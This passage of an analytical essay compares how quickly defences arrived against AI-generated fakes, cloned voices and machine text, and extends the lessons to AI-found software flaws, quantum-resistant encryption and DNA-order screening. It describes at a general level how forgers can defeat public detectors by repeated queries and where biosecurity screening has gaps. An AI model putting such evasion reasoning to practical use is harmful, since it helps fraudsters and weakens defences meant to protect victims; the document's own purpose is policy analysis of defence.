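The prediction that defence eventually benefits also assumes that defenders invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about companies that neglect cybersecurity. If D is zero in the formula, the attacker gets all A flaws, much as a household without a voice detector is exposed to every cloned call.

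### How many parties have to act

Signed photographs are evidence that a defence arrives late when many parties have to adopt it. If the camera, the editing software, the website and the viewer's app each support the standard half the time, independently of the others, only about 6% of pictures reach viewers with a usable record (0.5⁴).

Forgers seldom need as much cooperation as defenders do. One anonymous developer released FakeApp, for instance. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that exploiting a weakness usually takes less coordination than defending against every attack, and gives deepfakes as an example.

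The lags were shorter for Turnitin and Facebook, which could each act alone. Labels, which took up to 38 months, need both the generator's maker and the website to act.

A company that can act alone can deploy a defence quickly, but only if it wants to. OpenAI needed nobody else's help to use its text watermark, but waited about three years after it was ready.

### Open weights

Stable Diffusion is the best evidence that open weights delay or defeat defences, because other developers soon left out its watermark. *Deepfakes in the Foundation-Model Era* concludes that the share of generators that add marks limits how much marking can achieve, however good the marks are. If 60% of fakes come from generators that add a watermark, and checking programs can read 95% of those watermarks, they can identify 57% of all fakes. A perfect watermark would raise that only to 60%.

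Grok's sexualised images count against this explanation. xAI ran the generator on its own computers and could have blocked the requests. A maker's control over a generator protects people only if the maker uses that control to block harmful requests.

Open weights can also help defenders. Shykula and colleagues tested two detectors on clips from open and commercial generators. The detectors' AUCs were 57% and 71% on the open generators, but 35% and 48% on the commercial ones. Neither detector had trained on any of these generators, so the gap must have a cause other than training, such as the commercial clips' better picture quality. But researchers can legally retrain detectors only on the open generators' clips, because the service that supplied the commercial clips forbids using them for training.

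### The detection dilemma

A detector that anyone can use helps honest viewers, but forgers can use it too. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021), in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, argue that the more accessible a detector becomes, the more easily people can get around it. They consulted ten specialists from news organisations, technology companies and human rights work, and distinguished five levels of exposure:

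- **Published with its trained weights.** A forger can run a copy and train a generator to defeat it.
- **Open to unlimited queries.** A forger can submit altered versions of a fake until one passes.
- **Published as a design only.** A forger needs data and computing power to rebuild it.
- **Open to approved users.** The owner can watch for suspicious use and withdraw access.
- **Private.** Outsiders may not know that it exists.

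If a detector catches 99.9% of fakes, a forger needs to try about 1,000 altered versions on average before one passes (1 ÷ 0.001), assuming the attempts are independent. The forger may need more attempts if slightly different copies of one video all fail for the same reason. But if the detector reports a score, the forger can see which changes help and may need far fewer.

Research on machine-written text supports this explanation. Grover's developers used their detector to filter out the articles it could recognise. The remaining articles were harder to detect unless the developers retrained the detector on many of them. Developers can also withhold a working defence from the public because they fear evasion, as Google did when it restricted its image watermark checker to trusted testers.

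Signed photographs are an exception, because a forger can check as many signatures as they like without learning the secret key. Secrecy also doesn't help a detector recognize kinds of fakes it wasn't trained on. Leibowicz and colleagues note that the fakes in Facebook's contest were not designed to evade detection, but the detectors still did badly on unfamiliar ones.

Leibowicz and colleagues recommend "goldilocks exposure", in which a few trusted organisations get the strongest detectors and journalists vetted by other groups get weaker ones. This would let enough people use and improve the detectors. But journalists in poorer countries might get no access, and the researchers don't think any policy is best in every situation.

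The dilemma seems less serious when the forger is an amateur. A teenager who makes a fake of a classmate with a phone app is unlikely to test 1,000 versions against a detector, so a public detector could be worth having even if governments and skilled criminals can beat it.

### When publishing research helps attackers

Researchers face a similar choice when they publish a new technique. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publication helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain most if they are skilled enough to use the technique but could not have discovered it themselves. Defenders gain only if an effective remedy exists and they can get it to the people who need it.

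Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because the developer can usually write a repair within weeks and send it to everyone over the internet. During the GPT-2 debate, both OpenAI and its critics borrowed arguments from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that the comparison may mislead, because many misuses of AI exploit social habits that are hard to change.

By 2019, more than three years before ElevenLabs made voice cloning cheap and easy for everyone, criminals had cloned a chief executive's voice to get money from a company. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and which no software update can replace. Running a detector on every call would raise problems of privacy and false alarms, and might need a lot of computing power.

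A fraudster can use a published cloning method immediately, while a published detector doesn't protect a family until someone installs it on their phone. This helps explain why a 12-month research lead on voice cloning became a deployment lag of 47 months so far. Banks can install detectors themselves, so the same publications may help defenders at banks but attackers everywhere else.

Secrecy might do little harm to defenders that are large technology companies, since they could probably make the same discoveries themselves. But Shevlane and Dafoe consider only security, and publishing has other benefits, such as faster scientific progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that building AI for defence may also speed up offence, and treats how to steer the balance between them as an open question.

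### Who bears the harm

Sexual deepfakes are the clearest case in which the people harmed had no power to prevent it, and the deployment lag was more than eight years. Universities, by contrast, could buy a detector to address their own problem of cheating with ChatGPT, and they had one within five months.

American election ads are harder to explain this way. Politicians are the obvious targets of political deepfakes and also write the laws, but no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI. One likely reason is that politicians' own campaigns also benefit from using it.

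Of the six explanations, the number of parties that have to act and who bears the harm account best for the deployment lags. A telephone company could install voice detectors without waiting for camera makers or social networks, but its customers bear the losses. Signed photographs need many companies to cooperate, and none of them loses much if a viewer believes a fake. Old training data, open weights and the detection dilemma explain coverage better than they explain the lags, because they mostly affect how well a defence works once it is in use.

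### Seven cases but only four offences

This ranking of the explanations is tentative. Four of the seven cases start from the same event, the release of FakeApp in January 2018, so the table covers only four offensive technologies: face swaps, cloned voices, machine-written text and AI-generated pictures. With six explanations and four technologies, we can't reliably estimate how much each cause contributed.

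The table also selects for cases that became problems. A fake whose defence was ready on its first day might have caused no scandal and prompted little research to cite. Microsoft never released VALL-E 2, which led to no documented harm and has no row of its own. The finding that six of seven defences arrived late therefore probably overstates how often defences are late in general.

Some of the differences between cases depend on which dates we choose. For example, if we started from the free download of GPT-2 instead of ChatGPT, the lag for text would be longer than the lag for video detectors. The difference between signed photographs and video detectors depends less on the dates, because the lag for signing is years longer even if we count the Pixel 10 as ordinary use.

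Explanations are also easy to fit to lags we already know. A fairer test would be to take a new kind of fake, record who has to act and who bears the harm, and predict the deployment lag before anyone can measure it.

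## What the history predicts for other AI capabilities

The number of parties that have to act and the question of who bears the harm seem to explain most of the delay in defences against fakes, and neither is peculiar to fakes. The seven cases suggest five questions to ask about any new capability:

- Can people repair the target? A software company can correct a faulty program, but nobody can correct the human ear so that it rejects cloned voices.
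- Can defenders use the capability before attackers do? OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 gave them nine months, which was long enough for research but not for a working defence.
- Does the defence need the attacker's tool to cooperate? A watermark does, but a detector doesn't.
- How many parties must adopt the defence? Turnitin could act almost alone, while signed photographs need many companies to cooperate.
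- Who pays? Banks buy voice detectors because they may lose money themselves.

Software security, cryptography and biology all have enough evidence from 2025 and 2026 to try these questions on.

### Early access for defenders in software security

Software security looks like a good place to put defences first. Developers can correct a flaw in a program, and the patch stops every attack that relied on it. An AI model that helps attackers find flaws can also help developers find them first.

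On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* says the purpose is to give defenders "a head start". Partners include Amazon Web Services, Apple and Cisco. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations.

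OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is open to more people. It began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and grew in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Members could use a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of that version's successor.

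Companies that repaired their own code made quick progress. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Business customers of an Anthropic scanning tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a model already on public sale.

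Progress was much slower in open-source software, which many companies depend on but volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source flaws its models have found. On 2 November they were:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
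| Patched | 629 |

After almost seven months, about 12% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic said that writing a patch for a serious flaw takes two weeks on average. But people must first check that each flaw is real, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Some critics think even these totals are too flattering. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 of them since early September. The ledger may be slower to record fixes than the dashboard that gives 629. A stronger criticism concerns the 3,225 reports Anthropic sent without an outside check. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, received 45 reports and assessed 34. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still undecided, according to VulnCheck. At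 most 44% of those 34 were therefore real, compared with 94% of the findings the security firms reviewed.

Outsiders can't see all the benefits, though. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. The public figures therefore probably describe the slowest part of the programme. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier blames Anthropic for the uncertainty, objecting that the company withholds the details and asks people to trust it.

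The model of cyberattacks by Garfinkel and Dafoe shows why the backlog matters. It assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find. If they repair only a share r, the expected number of flaws left for an attacker is

A × (N − rD) ÷ N.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, of which the attacker finds 40 and the defenders find 90. If the defenders repair all 90, the attacker can still use four on average. If they repair only 12% of the 90, the attacker can use about 36. Maintainers presumably repair the worst flaws first, so defenders are really better off than this, but finding flaws ten times faster helps little if nobody has time to fix them.

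Much of that work falls on people who gain little from it. AI companies have paid for some of it. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* offers $10 million in credits for defensive work, but these pay for computing time, not maintainers' time. GitHub and Microsoft took over some of the checking in a pilot. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

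### From a patch to a repaired computer

A patch protects only the computers on which someone installs it. Several groups have measured how long that takes:

| Source of the measurement | What it covers | Time to patch |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon, year to October 2025 | Flaws on a US government list of those that attackers have used | Median 43 days, up from 32 |
| Moody's, data from February 2026 | Flaws that attackers are known to use | Median 87 days |
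| Moody's, same data | Other flaws | Median 107 days |
| A survey of research from 2025 | Hospital systems | Average 471 days |

The Verizon figures come from CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, which also reports that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the government list, down from 38% a year earlier. The credit-rating company's figures come from Poireault (2026), *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*. The hospital figure comes from Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*. All of these measurements predate Glasswing, so AI-generated reports didn't cause the delays.

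Attackers are much faster. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* cites an estimate by Google's security researchers that the mean time to exploitation fell to minus seven days in 2025, meaning attacks began on average a week before the patch came out. Installing patches faster can't prevent these attacks, but finding the flaw earlier can. This is the best argument for giving defenders early access.

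How long such a head start lasts depends on when attackers get an equally good model. Moody's cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that open-weight models trail the best ones in cyberattack skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten months. If defenders get a model four months (about 122 days) before an open model catches up, they have three weeks to find, check and report a flaw, because a maintainer needs 14 days to write a patch and the median user takes 87 days to install it. A seven-month lead would give them 16 weeks, but half of users would still take longer than 87 days to install the patch, and the average hospital would still be unprotected when the lead ran out.

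Guo and colleagues expected AI to help attackers more than defenders at first. An attacker can try again after a failure, but a company that installs a faulty patch may shut down its systems. They think defenders could win in the long run, because each repair makes the next flaw harder to find. A year before Glasswing, they also recommended early access for defenders.

So far the harm has been limited. Moody's knew of no documented attack by criminals or governments that matched what AI agents had done in the laboratories' own tests. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But the figure would also be low if developers had used a head start to fix the flaws before attackers found them.

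### Encryption that quantum computers can't break

Cryptographers have had a much longer head start. Most secure connections on the internet rely on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful time. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve them. No publicly known machine is large enough, and NIST published its first three quantum-resistant standards in August 2024. If the switch to quantum-resistant cryptography finishes before such a machine exists, the deployment lag will be negative.

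The switch is slow because almost everything that uses encryption has to change. In November 2024 NIST proposed retiring the vulnerable methods by 2035. Whether that is early enough depends on how long secrets have to last, since a spy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem as an inequality. If data must stay secret for x years, the switch takes y years, and a capable quantum computer arrives in z years, some of the data will be exposed if

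x + y > z.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years, and the hospital needs eight years to change its systems. The last records it sends with the old encryption must then stay secret until 28 years from now. If a machine that can break that encryption arrives in 15 years, the hospital has already started too late.

Progress has been fastest where few parties have to act. By October 2025 more than half of the web traffic from people that passed through Cloudflare, a large internet company, used quantum-resistant encryption, according to the company. A browser maker and the operator of a server can arrange this between them with ordinary updates, and most users never notice. Replacing the digital signatures that prove a website's identity also involves the authorities that issue certificates, and at that time hardly any websites had done it. (Signatures are less urgent, because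 nobody can use a future machine to forge a signature today.)

AI has begun to test the replacements too. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for a later signature standard. If breaking a key took about 2^128 steps, halving its strength would reduce that to 2^64, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

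The discovery came before anyone had put HAWK into products, so the deployment lag was less than zero, and abandoning HAWK wasted only the designers' work. Ten years later, the same discovery could have started another migration like the present one. Defenders therefore gain most from a new capability when they use it on designs that nobody has installed yet.

A harder test came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published further results, including a quantum attack on some problems related to those behind NIST's main standards. *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (December 2026) says the agency had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. A panel of cryptographers agreed that the attack doesn't break the standards but expected the attack to improve. NIST had partly prepared for this in 2025 by choosing a backup that relies on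 different mathematics. But a backup would also have to reach every browser and server, so organisations that can change methods easily will be safer than those that treat the present migration as the last.

### Screening orders for DNA

In biology the target is the human body, which nobody can patch quickly. But making a virus or a toxin from a computer design usually requires physical DNA, and most laboratories order it from specialist companies. These companies can therefore check orders before shipping them:

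1. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins.
2. Staff review any match and check who the customer is and why they want it.
3. The company ships the order, asks for more information, or refuses.

Several large suppliers of synthetic DNA agreed on a common procedure for screening orders in 2009, long before AI could design proteins well. Screening doesn't need the cooperation of whoever made the customer's AI model, so open weights don't undermine it the way they undermine watermarks.

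The main gap is that screening by DNA suppliers is voluntary in most countries. Screening costs money and takes staff time, while the benefit goes to everyone, so a company that skips it can charge less. Members of the suppliers' consortium have estimated their share of the market at about 80%, but a customer with bad intentions would look for a supplier in the other 20%. Buyers may also be able to bypass the suppliers by using small machines that make DNA in their own laboratories.

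Companies that screen can also make mistakes. In a test approved by the FBI, the MIT researchers Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered harmless fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The United States adopted rules in 2024 requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement.

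The response was faster when AI created a new gap. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found that screening software missed many AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins. The Microsoft-led team told the software's makers privately and helped them improve it before publishing in October 2025. The updated programs caught on average about 97% of the variants most likely to work, though they had no effect on suppliers that don't screen. The fix resembled a software patch more than a deepfake detector, because a handful of developers could update the programs and suppliers were already running them.

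### Two proposals that rely on sequencing

The best-known recent proposal for putting defences first is d/acc, by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he argued for accelerating technologies that favour defence, and gave the "d" several meanings, including defensive, decentralised and democratic. He wanted defences that work without a central authority deciding who deserves protection. His examples included vaccines and air filters against disease, secure software against hackers, and tools that help people judge what they read.

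Buterin separated hacking from misinformation because reasonable people usually agree on who the attacker is in hacking but often disagree about it in misinformation. The history of synthetic media supports this distinction. Few people defend a fraudster who uses a cloned voice, but political campaigns defend their AI-generated ads. This history also shows a difficulty for d/acc, because forgers can use any detector that is available to everyone. Glasswing avoids that problem by letting a company choose the defenders, but Buterin hoped to do without that sort of central control.

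In his update, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin conceded that building defences might not be enough if very powerful AI arrives soon. He suggested making users, deployers and developers legally liable for harm. If that wasn't enough, he thought governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, to give defenders time. Nielsen (2024) deals more directly with who pays, and describes the task as aligning a liberal society's institutions, including the market, with differential technological development, which the history of detectors suggests is the harder part.

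Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, start from the assumption that dangerous capabilities will spread. They note that training a model like GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that two years later. Society should therefore also reduce the harm that a capability does once people have it, which they call adaptation. They distinguish three ways to do so:

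- Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, for example through criminal penalties.
- Defence makes a harmful use less likely to succeed, as when a bank notices a cloned voice.
- Remedy limits the damage after a success, as when a platform removes a fake nude or a government reruns an election.

Several mediocre measures can achieve a lot together. If avoidance, defence and remedy each independently reduced the harm at its own stage by 40%, about 22% of the original harm would remain (0.6³). A single measure would have to be 78% effective to match that, and few defences against deepfakes are that effective.

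This approach fits the history better than a race between two technologies, because it includes laws, fact-checkers and habits. But knowing what to do doesn't guarantee that societies adapt. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and Europe took more than eight years to ban generators of sexual deepfakes. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend staged release and giving defenders access to strong AI, so like Buterin they want some delay, though a shorter and less drastic one.

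### Is synthetic media a poor guide?

These other fields seem unlikely to repeat the history of deepfakes. Deepfakes exploit human perception, which changes slowly, while engineers can repair programs and replace encryption. Guo and colleagues found the same difference in cyberattacks. In 2025 AI was already helping criminals deceive people on a large scale, but most AI-driven attacks on computer systems were still confined to research. Deepfake detectors also have to be retrained for each new generator, but software flaws normally stay fixed once they are patched.

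Governments may also act sooner when more is at stake. They tolerated sexual deepfakes for years, partly because the victims had little power, but a disabled power grid would hurt everyone, including people in government. Bernardi and colleagues mention that two American research agencies were paying for AI tools to repair critical software before attackers had comparable ones.

Being able to repair a target solves only part of the problem. Organisations took a median of 87 days to install patches for flaws that criminals were already using, even though many of them had money, experts and an obvious reason to hurry. Quantum-resistant encryption doesn't depend on human perception, but it still has to reach millions of separate systems. Some suppliers still don't screen DNA, although others had been doing so for 14 years before AI-designed proteins became a concern.

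The history of synthetic media is a poor guide to whether good defences against other AI capabilities can exist, because software flaws and weak encryption have lasting fixes and convincing fakes may not. It is a better guide to how long a defence takes to reach people, since that depends on adoption and payment, which look similar in all these fields. High stakes have helped most where a few organisations control the fix.

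### Foresight and control over timing

The differential approach of Sandbrink and colleagues depends on whether people can foresee a technology's effects and influence when technologies arrive. In synthetic media, people foresaw the techniques much better than they foresaw who would be harmed. Friedman and the speech researchers prepared early for fakes in their own fields. But public warnings focused more on elections than on sexual images, and OpenAI worried more about people using GPT-2 for propaganda than for school essays.

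Researchers often developed defensive tools early, but companies rarely managed to delay offensive ones. The exceptions were cases where one company controlled the only good version, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 for a few months and Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

Both conditions are therefore sometimes met, as Sandbrink and colleagues found, but the history suggests a third condition, that someone is able and willing to deliver the defence. Low-emission energy, their opening example of managing the order in which technologies arrive, illustrates this. Solar panels worked for decades before subsidies and falling prices persuaded many people to install them.

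### Three predictions

If adoption and payment matter as much as the seven cases suggest, the following should happen:

1. Verizon's report for 2028 will put the median time for patching flaws on the government's list above 32 days, the figure from before the recent rise. AI will write patches faster, but thousands of organisations will still have to test and install them. A median of 32 days or less would show that AI can speed up delivery as well as discovery.
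2. At the end of 2028, more than 80% of the human web traffic that Cloudflare handles will use quantum-resistant encryption, but fewer than half of publicly trusted websites will have quantum-resistant certificates. If certificates catch up by then, the number of parties matters less than it did for signed photographs.
3. If researchers repeat the MIT test in 2028, more than a quarter of the DNA suppliers that no law obliges to screen will still ship the fragments. A lower share would mean that voluntary screening can work even when those who pay for it get little of the benefit.
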